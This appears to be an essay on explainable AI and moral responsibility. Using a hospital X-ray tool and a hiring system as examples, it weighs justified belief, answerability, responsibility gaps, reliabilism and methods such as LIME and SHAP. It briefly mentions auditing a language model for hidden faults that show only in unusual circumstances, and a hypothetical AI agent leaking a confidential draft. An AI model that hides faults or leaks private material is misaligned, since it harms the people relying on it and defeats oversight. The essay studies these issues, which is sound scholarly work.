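Davidovic says only that people who exert control "might need" explanations of the training data, and that claim still holds. The manager should still find out what was in the data so that she knows what to test. If it included no children's films, she can collect some and try the tool on them before anyone relies on it.

She also needs test results for the exact version she plans to use, from conditions like those at the new hospital, and new results when the developer changes the tool. A small local trial may not be enough. If the tool reads 77 of 100 films correctly, its true accuracy there could plausibly be from 69% to 85%, so she can't tell whether it is better or worse than the doctors, who are right 80% of the time. If it reads 770 of 1,000 correctly, the range is about 74.4% to 79.6%, which is just narrow enough to conclude that the tool is worse.

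She should also want an audit if the system is a general-purpose language model that might behave badly only in unusual circumstances. She needs to know what access the auditors had, what they looked for, and how often their methods find planted faults, but she doesn't have to understand the model's internals herself.

This is no longer one type of explanation, since a datasheet helps explain why a tool might fail, while a test result may only show that it does. Both are still information about the system as a whole, so Davidovic's broader contrast between overseers and people who need a particular output explained mostly holds. Explanations of individual outputs still have a limited use for the manager. If she suspects that the tool relies on a hospital tag, heat maps of a few tagged films may support the suspicion, and she could test it by removing the tags and running the tool again.

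## Whether a responsible person needs a justified belief

Davidovic would probably want the medical director to be given enough explanation of the X-ray tool to form a justified belief. Whether the director needs such a belief depends partly on what "responsible" means, and people use the word in at least five ways.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the tool misreads a bedside film, the ward doctor follows it, and a patient's pneumonia goes untreated. The director could be responsible in any of these senses:

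| Kind | Meaning | The medical director |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The harm would not have happened if the person had acted differently | If she had kept the tool off bedside films, the doctor might have found the pneumonia |
| Blameworthiness | Others can fittingly resent or reproach the person | The family can fittingly be angry with her if she was at fault |
| Answerability | The person owes certain people an explanation of her conduct | She owes the family an account of why the hospital used the tool |
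| Legal liability | The law can make the person pay or punish her | A court might order payment even if nobody was at fault |
| Forward-looking duty | The person's role obliges her to guard against a type of harm | She must take precautions against misread films before anything goes wrong |

A person can cause harm without being to blame for it. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who turns on a light and, through circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour.

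The word "accountability" causes confusion because it is used in two senses. Baum, Mantel and colleagues use it to mean blameworthiness, while Davidovic uses it for something that may require only knowing why the decision was A and not B, for instance to check that the reasons were fair. She thinks software such as LIME could sometimes provide accountability in this second sense, but that responsibility needs a person.

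The distinction is useful, but LIME may not even provide accountability. In the "not bad" example, its scores misdescribed how the classifier worked, so an institution that relied on them could check reasons the system never used. LIME also can't explain why the ward doctor followed the tool.

### The epistemic condition and the responsibility gap

Aristotle held that people are responsible for an action only if it originates in them and they are not ignorant of what they are doing. Philosophers now call these the control condition and the epistemic condition. As Coeckelbergh (2019) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, modern versions of the epistemic condition concern whether people were aware of their action, its consequences and its moral significance, and sometimes of the alternatives. Aristotle also included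 knowledge of the instrument a person is using. Coeckelbergh thinks this deserves more attention, because people who rely on an opaque system may not know their instrument well enough to know what they are doing.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues ask whether the person is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant description. In their main example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects an application from April, a Black woman, because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April's application, but if he has no way of discovering the bias, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. On this view, he may be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

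A person can be "in a position to know" something without believing it. If the figure of 65% for bedside films was in a report on the director's desk, she could meet this condition without having opened the report.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, for machines that learn and act autonomously. According to Coeckelbergh, the problem is that people may have too little control over such machines to be responsible for what the machines do. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, describes the worry more broadly, as a failure of both the control condition and the epistemic condition. An explanation can help only with the epistemic condition. Someone may understand an automated anti-missile system very well and still be unable to intervene in time, although she controlled the decision to switch it on.

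An obvious response is to hold the people who bought or developed the system responsible. Baum, Mantel and colleagues call this *indirect responsibility*, meaning that a person is responsible for an outcome because an earlier fault of hers led to it, such as failing to stay informed. They doubt that it will usually close the gap. Many people contribute to a system, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen the harm. Even the least biased system that anyone could build may treat a few people unfairly, and its developers may then have done nothing wrong.

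They therefore want a person to make each decision, with an explanation of the system's recommendation. In the hospital, that person would be the ward doctor. The director is directly responsible for authorising the tool, but at most indirectly responsible for a particular misread film.

Davidovic returned to the problem in *Bridging Responsibility Gaps for Warfighting AI* (2025). Werner (2025) describes the paper in *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Publishes Groundbreaking Research on Responsibility*, a notice from the company where Davidovic is chief ethics officer. According to the notice, she distinguishes several kinds of gap, including those due to opaque algorithms and those due to decisions shared among many people, and calls for clearer allocation of responsibility from development through to review after an operation. An explanation might help with opacity, but if nobody knows whose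 decision it was, the institution has to assign the decision to someone.

### Davidovic's two arguments

Davidovic compresses two arguments for a justified belief into one sentence of her 2023 article. One concerns permission to use the system:

1. A person may use a system that can do serious harm only if she has a justified belief that using it is acceptable.
2. Without enough of an explanation, she cannot form that belief.
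3. So without enough of an explanation, she may never use the system.

The other concerns excuses:

1. On some accounts, a person is responsible for a harm only if she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. Without enough of an explanation, she does not know them.
3. She is not to blame for her ignorance.
4. So on those accounts, she is not responsible for the harm.

These arguments require the director to know different things. To have permission, she must justifiably believe that using the tool is acceptable. She loses the excuse of ignorance only if she knows, or should have known, what is wrong with the tool. She can meet either condition without the other. If good but misleading evidence persuades her that the tool works well on all films, she justifiably believes that using it is acceptable, but she doesn't know about the problem with bedside films. If she knows that the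 tool is right on only 65% of bedside films, she can't justifiably believe that doctors should follow it on those films.

If the director signs without reading anything, she gambles with the patients' health, even if the tool turns out to be excellent and no patient is worse off, because she would have signed just as readily for a bad tool. The requirement of a justified belief therefore seems right as a standard for her conduct, despite the objection to the argument from permission that only the tool's actual quality matters. The requirement can also be less demanding than it sounds. In an emergency with no doctor free to read films, she might justifiably believe that using a poorly tested tool is better than leaving the films unread.

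The second premise depends on how much explanation is enough and whether a good test record could justify the belief by itself. The tool's overall figure gives the director some justification, because it is higher than the doctors' and so suggests that using the tool will reduce errors overall. But she has no good reason to think the tool is acceptable for each group of patients, and it is not acceptable for bedside patients.

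### When ignorance is the fault

The weakest premise in the argument from excuse is that the person is not to blame for her ignorance. Suppose the director has seen only the tool's overall accuracy, knows that accuracy can vary between kinds of film, and signs without asking for more. She doesn't know that the tool is bad at reading bedside films, but she knows she hasn't checked how accuracy varies, and that is enough to put her at fault. Coeckelbergh similarly suggests that relying on an AI system without knowing how it reaches its outputs is at least problematic overreliance, and may be a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility.

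The argument from permission strengthens this objection. If it is wrong to use a system without a justified belief, someone who knows she lacks that belief and uses the system anyway can't offer the lack as her excuse. Davidovic's two conclusions can therefore both be true of one person only if she blamelessly fails to realise that her grounds are inadequate. An example might be a director whose training never taught her that accuracy can vary between kinds of film, and the fault may then lie with whoever appointed her. Baum, Mantel and colleagues similarly suggest that if Herbert lacks the background knowledge to suspect that a system is biased, someone else may be indirectly responsible for not having prepared him for the role.

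However, the director is to blame for not asking only if she was in a position to know that she should ask. Her ignorance makes her responsible for a harm only if her failure to ask made a difference to it. If she never asked about bedside films, but a later software fault that nobody could have foreseen harmed a patient, her ignorance about the films does not make her responsible.

Even on bedside films, asking would not have prevented every error. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the doctors would have correctly read 56 of the 70 films the tool misread and got the other 14 wrong. The director was equally careless towards all 70 patients, but her carelessness affected the reading of only 56 films.

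### When a justified belief is the excuse

A justified belief can also reduce blame. In one version of Herbert's case, the hiring system is accredited, and he justifiably believes it is unbiased. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that he is not to blame for being unaware of the bias, and so is not indirectly responsible for the discrimination. Since he also has no access to the system's reasons, he is not directly responsible for it either.

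The same could happen to a careful director. Suppose she asks for accuracy figures for each kind of film, and an independent tester reports 95% for both. The tester has made a mistake that the director could not reasonably have noticed. She authorises the tool for all films, and doctors who follow it at the bedside make more errors than they would have without it. She had the justified belief Davidovic wants her to have, so nobody can fittingly blame her for the errors.

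A director whose belief is true may not be to blame either. If she knows the correct figures and allows the tool only on standing films, she can foresee that it will misread 40 of every 800. Doctors alone would misread 160, so authorising it is still the right decision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two defences in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A justification shows that the conduct was not faulty, while an excuse concedes that something was wrong with the conduct but denies that the person is to blame. The director who knew the correct figures has a justification, and the director who trusted the mistaken report has an excuse.

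This is awkward for Davidovic's proposal if the purpose of control is to have someone to blame. The better an institution informs the responsible person, the less often it can blame her, provided she acts on what she learns.

One answer is to separate responsibility for the decision from blame for the result:

| What the director did | Is she responsible for authorising the tool? | Is she to blame for errors on bedside films? |
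|---|---|---|
| She knew the bedside figure and let doctors follow the tool there anyway | Yes | Yes |
| She saw only the overall figure and knowingly asked for nothing more | Yes | Yes, where asking would have prevented the error |
| She relied on a careful test report that turned out to be wrong | Yes | No |

In each case the decision was hers, and the hospital can ask her to defend it. This answers the objection if the hospital wants someone accountable for the decision, but not if it wants someone to blame for every harm. In the case of the mistaken report, nobody is to blame for the harm to some patients unless the tester was careless. Davidovic lists blame, liability to defensive harm and liability to punitive harm as different aims of assigning moral responsibility, but doesn't say which the justified belief is meant to serve.

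The director who asked for nothing more is responsible even though she has no justified belief that the tool is acceptable for bedside patients. So a person can be responsible without a justified belief, but she needs one to make the decision properly, and the argument from permission supports that much.

### Liability without fault

The law can hold someone liable for a harm whether or not anyone was at fault, which avoids the question of what that person believed. This is called *strict liability*. Davidovic mentions an arrangement in which the system's owner would count as being in control and be responsible for its malfunctions. Baum, Mantel and colleagues similarly suggest that the law could make the registered keeper of a car pay for damage arising from its operation, even if nobody is morally responsible. A hospital could likewise have to compensate a patient whether or not anyone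 established what the director knew.

Criminal punishment without fault is much harder to defend. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (Kiener, 2022) considers punishing military commanders this way when their autonomous weapons kill people unlawfully. Kiener objects that offences that require no fault are normally minor and carry little stigma, while a war crime is extremely serious. The law also normally places the costs of a dangerous activity on those who benefit most from it, and the commander is not clearly the main beneficiary.

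Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, also reject strict liability. They want courts to adapt the existing rules on commanders and accomplices by recognising "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". This could bring back a knowledge requirement, since international law generally holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew of them or had reason to know. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) notes that, under current law, accidents involving military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when people have neither intent nor knowledge.

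### Taking responsibility at will

A person might volunteer for responsibility instead of waiting for a court to assign liability. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a high-ranking commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for anything autonomous weapons do under her command. They called this "blank check" responsibility. Because she accepts responsibility by agreement, she would not have to foresee or understand each harm.

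Kiener replies that nobody can become blameworthy simply by declaring it, because blame implies a fault. If the commander was not at fault, her declaration doesn't make blame fitting, and if she was, others could blame her without it. If the arrangement is instead treated as strict criminal liability and she must accept it to hold her post, it faces the same objections as ordinary strict liability. If she can refuse, the responsibility gap may remain.

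Kiener argues that people can instead take *answerability*, which means obliging themselves to explain a harm to those with standing to ask. Further obligations may follow, such as to apologise, check on the victims and prevent similar harm. A person can take answerability before or after the harm. Kiener compares this to promising, which gives another person authority over what the promiser must do. People value having that authority. Victims likewise have an interest in someone owing them an answer, because this acknowledges that what happened to them was more than a natural misfortune or a matter for an insurer. It also gives them an active role, since they can hold the person to the obligation or release her from it.

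Only people involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way. A stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victims or draw attention away from those who should come forward.

The director could therefore take responsibility for the errors caused by the mistaken test report, though she was not to blame for them. She could do this without a justified belief about the tool. But she would then owe an explanation, which would be poor if she knew almost nothing about the tool.

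Kiener acknowledges that people who are free to take responsibility may also decline it. He thinks they are sometimes obliged to take it, especially when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so. An institution could also make accepting answerability a condition of certain jobs. He thinks this avoids the objections to strict criminal liability because the person accepts a duty to answer, not exposure to punishment.

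### Strict moral answerability

On another view, the director must answer for the errors whether or not she agreed to do so. Kiener (2025) develops this idea in a book about what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox. Under his *strict moral answerability*, a person can be morally answerable for a harm without being at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver isn't to blame, but many people would still expect him to respond to the parents differently from how a bystander would.

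Baum, Kiener and colleagues base this answerability on the person's forward-looking duty. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during an operation. Such duties come with the role and determine what the person must answer for later. Their main example is a research leader who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence. If the agent leaks a confidential draft, she must answer for the leak, even if she instructed the agent properly and checked its work, and nothing in its earlier behaviour suggested it would do this.

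The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for their conduct only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. If the research leader could not have foreseen the leak, she had no such opportunity. Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply, following Kiener, that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. The reasons for taking precautions are the same as the reasons against causing the harm, so she was already responding to them when she took precautions.

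When someone demands an answer, the responsible person may justify or excuse what happened, show that the harm was outside her role, or deny that the system caused it. If she can't do any of these, she can acknowledge the harm or apologise. Victims keep their claim to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the system did.

The director is therefore answerable for the errors caused by the mistaken report. She had a duty to guard against misread films, and she could have ordered a trial at her own hospital before relying on the tester. Being answerable still seems to require some knowledge, because she can't take precautions against a type of harm she has no reason to expect. But it would be enough for her to know that such tools sometimes misread films, which is much less than a justified belief that the tool is acceptable.

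The manufacturer may have to answer too. Baum, Kiener and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity divided among people. If a system fails to follow reasonable instructions, its user and its provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. Kiener therefore argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. However, the fact that many people must answer for a harm doesn't guarantee that any of them is to blame or settle who should pay compensation.

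Baum, Mantel and colleagues doubted that answerability would be enough for April, because a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone and call for sanctions. Their doubt is plausible when somebody has wronged the victim and it is hard to find out who, but less plausible when everyone acted carefully. A family harmed because of the mistaken test report may want to blame the director, but this would be unfair to her.

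### Whether a gap is a problem

If responsibility gaps are harmless, an institution has less reason to demand that anyone meet the epistemic condition. Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that it is unclear when these gaps occur, if we accept a plausible constraint on when they can arise. He also argues that even if they do occur, people who worry about them must say more about why they are bad. He rejects the two main worries, about the gaps' consequences and about violations of the rules for conduct in war.

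The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) asks whether we should satisfy people's desire to blame someone or help them overcome it. Blame can help defend shared values, so the answer may differ between uses of AI.

Kevin Jon Heller, whose view *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* criticises, argues that accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist, since a human soldier who kills someone by mistake may also have committed no crime. The same test could apply to the hospital. Out of 1,000 films, doctors alone misread 200, while doctors who follow the tool only on standing films misread 80. Even if nobody is to blame for any of those 80, the tool reduces the number of errors for which nobody is to blame if more than 80 of the original 200 were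 honest mistakes.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues give two reasons to close responsibility gaps. The first is that people who can expect blame have a reason to take care. If only the developer could be responsible, the many companies using a system might apply it carelessly. The second reason is justice. They compare April with a woman harmed by a natural disaster. If the gap stays open, neither can justly blame anyone, but this seems wrong in April's case because people built and used the system that harmed her.

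The hospital has a good reason to make somebody answer for the tool, since a director who expects questions is more likely to ask about bedside films. But a duty to compensate or explain can also encourage care, so this doesn't show that somebody must be blameworthy. The argument from justice is stronger for discrimination than for an honest misreading, which is unlikely to express disrespect for the patient. Baum, Mantel and colleagues themselves accept some responsibility gaps. They would allow one for autonomous vehicles if the vehicles proved clearly safer than human drivers and left no time for a person to take over, but not for lethal autonomous weapons, where they think the stakes are too high.

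### Reasons owed to the people affected

The director's knowledge matters for judging her conduct, and Coeckelbergh adds that she also owes reasons to the people her decision affects. For example, a judge who extends a prison sentence on an AI system's advice must be able to tell the prisoner why. If she can't, she doesn't fully know what she is doing, and she also fails the prisoner, who can rightfully demand a reason.

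Coeckelbergh thinks the human should give this explanation, with technical methods only as an aid. The human doesn't have to describe everything that contributed to the decision, but does have to work out what the other person wants and needs to know. Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people affected. He also thinks we should probably not demand more from users of AI than from anyone else who has to explain a decision. Some decisions, as in high-frequency trading and some military uses, are so fast or numerous that any explanation would come too late. In these cases, he suggests that society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

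A justified belief may not be enough to answer the family of a patient whose pneumonia the tool missed. The director can explain why the hospital used it by describing the tests and comparing the tool's results with the doctors', but she can't use those results to explain why it missed the pneumonia on this film. If the family asks about that, she may have to find out more or admit that nobody knows.

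Some explanations let people challenge a system's decisions about them. Davidovic puts these under a separate purpose, democratic engagement and consent. Coeckelbergh holds that being responsible includes giving reasons to the people affected. On this view, the director would need to be able to explain her decision to the family, even if she already had good grounds for it.

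## What can justify the belief: proven reliability or reasons for the output

The belief Davidovic asks for needs different evidence depending on what it is about. The medical director might believe that the X-ray tool is reliable in general, that it is reliable at her hospital, or that it has read a particular film correctly. Good evidence for one of these beliefs can give almost no support to another.

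### Three beliefs about one tool

The tool's 89% record comes from the first hospital. It supports the belief that the tool will stay about that accurate there, as long as nobody changes the tool and the mix of films stays the same. It is weak evidence that the tool is reliable in general, because a single hospital may be unusual. The director would need results from many hospitals with different patients and equipment to justify that broader belief, and even then a good average could hide a bad result at one of them.

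Nor does the record justify a belief about the second hospital. The forecast of 77% there assumed that the tool would read each kind of film as well as before, and only a local trial can show whether it does. Suppose the director has it read ten bedside films and it gets seven right. The *Wilson interval*, a standard way to calculate the range of true accuracies that fit such a result, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

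where *p* is the share of films read correctly, *n* is the number of films, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For seven out of ten, the range is about 40% to 89%. Doctors are right on 80% of bedside films, so the tool could be much worse than they are, or better. If it reads 65 of 100 films correctly, the range is about 55% to 74%, and the director can justifiably believe that it doesn't match the doctors. The number of films makes the difference here, since 70 out of 100 would give about 60% to 78%, which is also enough. Both conclusions assume that the trial films are typical of the second hospital and that its doctors are as good as those at the first.

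Even a large trial doesn't establish whether the tool is right about one film, and the same output can deserve very different confidence at different hospitals. Suppose again that the tool looks only for pneumonia, and that on bedside films it correctly classifies 80% of the patients who have the disease and 50% of those who don't. At the first hospital, half the bedside patients have pneumonia. Out of 100 films, the tool correctly reports pneumonia on 40 and wrongly reports it on 25, so a report of pneumonia is right 40/65 = 62% of the time. At the second hospital, where 20% have it, 100 films produce 16 correct reports of pneumonia and 40 false ones. A report of pneumonia there is right only 29% of the time, while a report of no pneumonia is right 91% of the time.

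These figures are still averages over many films. A single film may belong to several groups, such as chest films, bedside films and bedside films with an implant, and the tool's accuracy may differ between them. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the *generality problem*. A narrower group fits the film better but contains fewer past films from which to measure the tool's accuracy.

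### The case for proven reliability

According to *reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this idea to medical AI in 2021 and called the result *computational reliabilism*. In one of their examples, which Buijsman quotes in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, doctors can justifiably trust the chemotherapy dose an AI system recommends because the system is reliable.

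This kind of reliability requires more than a good test score. Durán also asks for "reliability indicators", which come from formal methods, performance measurements, the competence of experts and the research culture around the system. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. The X-ray networks that could recognise hospitals would fail for a similar reason, but only once somebody had discovered what they were responding to. Strict reliabilism therefore depends on some explanation of the system as a whole, though not of each output.

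Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on proven reliability when explanations are missing. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) recounts that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Meanwhile, some treatments backed by a convincing theory harmed patients. London prefers the evidence of clinical trials, and warns that choosing an explainable but less accurate system could leave diseases undiagnosed.

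Buijsman answers that aspirin is a treatment, not a decision. A doctor who prescribes it can give reasons that other doctors can judge, such as trial results or her experience with similar patients. This is right about diagnosis, but it doesn't undermine London's comparison for the medical director, who decides whether to authorise the tool. The tool's success in a local trial gives her the same sort of reason to authorise it as aspirin's success in trials gives a doctor to prescribe it.

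Maya Krishnan reached a similar conclusion in 2020 after considering three uses for explanations. The first is justifying beliefs, which she argues reliability can do. The second is detecting discrimination, for which she recommends comparing outcomes between groups. The third is helping people reconcile their own judgement with the system's, and she thinks it is enough for them to know which features the system considered. Buijsman doubts this last answer, because showing people feature scores has done little to improve their reliance on systems in experiments. Baum, Mantel and colleagues point out that developers often can't compare outcomes between groups because they have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation.

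Durán and Jongsma add that explanations can't provide better grounds than reliability does. A heat map comes from a second program, and a user needs some reason to think that it describes the AI system correctly. If a third program explains the second, the same question arises. In a 2023 chapter, Buijsman argues that this regress is avoidable because some explanations capture part of a system's behaviour. For instance, anyone can check a counterfactual explanation by making the change it describes and running the system again. But then the user trusts the explanation because it passed a test, so explanations need a record of reliability too.

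A justified belief about the tool doesn't settle whether the director may use it. In his 2026 paper, Buijsman separates *epistemic justification*, which concerns the grounds for a belief, from *normative justification*, which concerns whether using a system is right. He argues only about normative justification and does not claim that epistemic justification requires explanations. The director may have excellent grounds for believing that the tool is right on 95% of standing films and still be wrong to introduce it if her doctors would then stop reading films carefully and make worse decisions overall.

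### Herbert's disagreement with the system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues give the best case for wanting reasons as well as reliability. They extend their example of Herbert, the hiring manager, and April, the applicant:

1. The system recommends three candidates. April is in its top ten but not its top three.
2. Herbert has already read the top ten applications and put April in his own top three. She has more relevant experience than most, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad.
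3. His reasons are good but not conclusive, so a contrary recommendation should make him think again.
4. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system as reliable, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden bugs or biases.
5. The system may be wrong, perhaps because it is biased against Black women. Or it may be right, because people with April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs.
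6. Herbert can't tell which of these is true, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary.

Herbert doesn't know whether following the system would wrong April or whether overruling it would harm his company. Even if he wanted to harm the company, he wouldn't know which candidate to choose. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that he doesn't meet the epistemic condition and so is not directly responsible for the decision.

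Herbert could side with whichever of them has the better track record. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept that this helps in some cases, but the two records may be equally good. In hiring, a record is also hard to establish because a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

Where records exist, a doctor can use them to settle many disagreements with the tool. If each X-ray film is treated as a yes-or-no question and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the tool's, then on standing films the tool alone is right 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of the time and the doctor alone is right 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of the time. When they disagree, the tool is therefore right in 19 cases out of 23, or 83%. On bedside films the figures are 13% and 28%, so the tool is right in only 32% of disagreements. The doctor can use these figures without any explanation of the output. If both were right 80%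 of the time, each would be right in half of their disagreements, and the doctor would be in Herbert's position.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues also argue that, without an explanation, a recommendation is pointless if it agrees with what the person already thinks and undermines the person's responsibility if it doesn't. The first claim is too strong. On bedside films, the doctor and the tool are both right 52% of the time and both wrong 7% of the time. When they agree, they are right 88% of the time (52 cases out of 59), so the doctor has better grounds for her diagnosis than her own 80% accuracy.

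Reasons for outputs therefore matter most to someone who decides individual cases without a useful track record to rely on. But the medical director isn't judging any particular film when she authorises the tool, so accuracy figures for each kind of film at her own hospital can justify her belief.

### Whether current methods can state a system's reasons

Herbert needs a reason explanation that states the system's motivating reasons, the considerations that actually led to the recommendation, even if they were bad ones. For example, someone may eat spinach because she mistakenly thinks it is a good source of iron, and that belief explains why she eats it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues don't assume that a system is aware of its reasons. They use "motivating reason" more loosely, for any piece of information that plays a suitable part in producing the output.

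A list of the relevant facts would not be enough, because Herbert and the system may have the same facts but draw different reasons from them. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system stops counting Yale in April's favour and also counts the bribe against her, as a sign of poor moral character. Herbert, who has few scruples, also disregards Yale, but he counts the bribe in her favour because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. He would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, but not whether the bribe only cancelled the advantage of Yale or also counted against her. A reason explanation has to specify this and how strong each reason was.

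Baum, Mantel and colleagues admit that reason explanations face serious obstacles. A system may have learned its task without anything like a process of reasoning, or it may have one that is inaccessible or too complicated for people to grasp. They suggest building a simpler system that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar cases and whose reasons people can state. LIME already approximates a system in roughly this way, but they regard its scores as only a starting point for reason explanations.

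Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) are more pessimistic in *Justifiability and AI*. They compare LIME to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and departs from it elsewhere. If a bank refuses Steve a loan, LIME may produce a plausible list of factors, which they call a rationalisation. The list would be different for Stacey, and neither list describes how the bank's system works.

They make the same criticism of SHAP, another popular method, which averages how much each input changes the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. In the earlier example, the review "not bad", adding "not" first changes nothing, but adding it after "bad" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.8, so "not" scores +0.4. Adding "bad" first lowers the probability by 0.4, and adding "bad" second raises the probability by 0.4, so "bad" scores zero. LIME gave "bad" a small positive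 score, so the two methods disagree, and neither shows that the classifier responds to the combination.

Even so, LIME may contribute to accountability in Davidovic's weaker sense. In another version of the hiring case, an explanation highlights April's university, her hobbies and her zip code. Herbert may recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and start to suspect discrimination. He can then look for evidence by checking how the system rates other candidates with similar profiles. If LIME highlights nothing suspicious, the institution still can't conclude that the decision was fair, so LIME can't provide this accountability alone.

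### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. A bank's fraud detector can flag a payment without an explanation, because the customer can confirm whether they made it. A refused loan does require an explanation, so Robbins would not let machine learning decide who gets a loan.

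One objection to accepting a good track record in place of reasons is that if the world's best heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, nobody would defend it by saying that the best surgeon did it. But in that case we have overwhelming independent evidence that the sponge shouldn't be there. The example shows that specific evidence can defeat a track record, not that a track record can't justify a belief when there is no such evidence.

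Robbins also thinks that explanations make machine learning redundant, because using an explanation requires knowing which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program. Buijsman replies in his 2023 chapter that people can often judge what they can't reduce to rules. For example, they can tell whether someone has identified a cat for good reasons without being able to write down exact rules for recognising cats. Babic and colleagues add that we may know which considerations matter without knowing their weights. A law school might decide to admit students on their grades and test scores alone, and still need a model to find the best way to combine the two.

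Robbins's own medical example fits the reliability view. He argues that the outputs of an algorithm that classifies moles don't need explanations, because the only consequence of a "malignant" label is a biopsy, and dermatologists don't have to explain their first impressions either. But a "benign" label can leave a cancer untreated. He acknowledges that the algorithm is less accurate on dark skin. An accuracy figure for each skin type would reveal that problem more directly than explanations of single outputs.

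### Deferring to a system and acting under uncertainty

Lange thinks users should defer to a reliable system by default, and treats its output as one reason to add to their own. Users may have four grounds for not deferring. They may have evidence that the system probably didn't consider. The question may lie outside the area where people have validated the system, as with children's films at the hospital. There may be evidence of bias or recurring errors, as with bedside films. Or a comparably reliable authority may disagree, which is Herbert's situation if he is as reliable as the hiring system. Lange's account correctly implies that Herbert shouldn't defer automatically, but he still has to find a way to decide.

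In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) considers what soldiers and weapons would have to know about their targets. Suppose a soldier sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion is true, but the organisation also helps combatants, so the soldier was right only by luck. Devitt argues that the protection of civilians shouldn't depend on luck. A drone that normally confirms targets through its camera, a human operator and separate intelligence may have to abandon the mission if it loses contact with the last two.

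A belief with good grounds can also be true by luck. In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank is aiming at a building when her usually reliable data feed warns her that civilians are in front of it. The enemy has faked the warning, but by coincidence there are civilians there. Many philosophers would deny that she knows this, because she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Davidovic requires justified belief rather than knowledge, so the soldier meets that standard. This seems right for judging the soldier's conduct, though whoever designed the feed should still protect it against such tricks.

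Devitt proposes a *Bayesian virtue epistemology* to allow justified action under uncertainty within the laws of war. Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree, which new evidence should raise or lower. Virtue epistemology asks whether people reach the truth through their own competence. In the hospital example, the director wouldn't need to be certain, but her confidence should match the evidence, which she should have obtained competently. Given a report of pneumonia on a bedside film at the second hospital, she would put the probability of pneumonia at 29%, because she had found out how common it is there. This suits Davidovic's purpose well, because the confidence the director ought to have can then depend on how much harm an error would do.

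### Replacing explanations with justifications

Babic and colleagues would ask people to provide normative reasons for a decision, meaning reasons that count in favour of it, rather than ask for the system's motivating reasons. They compare this to an appeal in an American federal court, where the appeal judges examine the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and don't usually try to discover what really moved that judge.

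In the main example, an algorithm ranks 100 patients who are waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are White, in their fifties and in poor health, and the other 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. Someone would have to defend this ranking by appeal to considerations such as need, the chance of a successful transplant and the years of life each patient would gain, because describing how the algorithm produced it would not make it acceptable. People could also understand an algorithm perfectly and still have good reason to distrust it, for instance if it reduced the chances of anyone who drove a red sports car.

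This approach has trouble with hidden discrimination. Robbins imagines an algorithm that correctly labels someone a dangerous criminal, but because of the person's race. There may be good reasons for the label, but the algorithm's actual reason doesn't justify it. Babic and colleagues can look for such problems in the pattern of outcomes. If a policy of treating the sickest flu patients first led hospitals to refuse Black patients four times as often as White ones, they would want to know whether the White patients were sicker or the hospitals were worse at recognising illness in Black patients. But to find out, someone has to investigate how the decisions were made, which is a kind of explanation. A pattern may also fail to reveal an injustice to one person.

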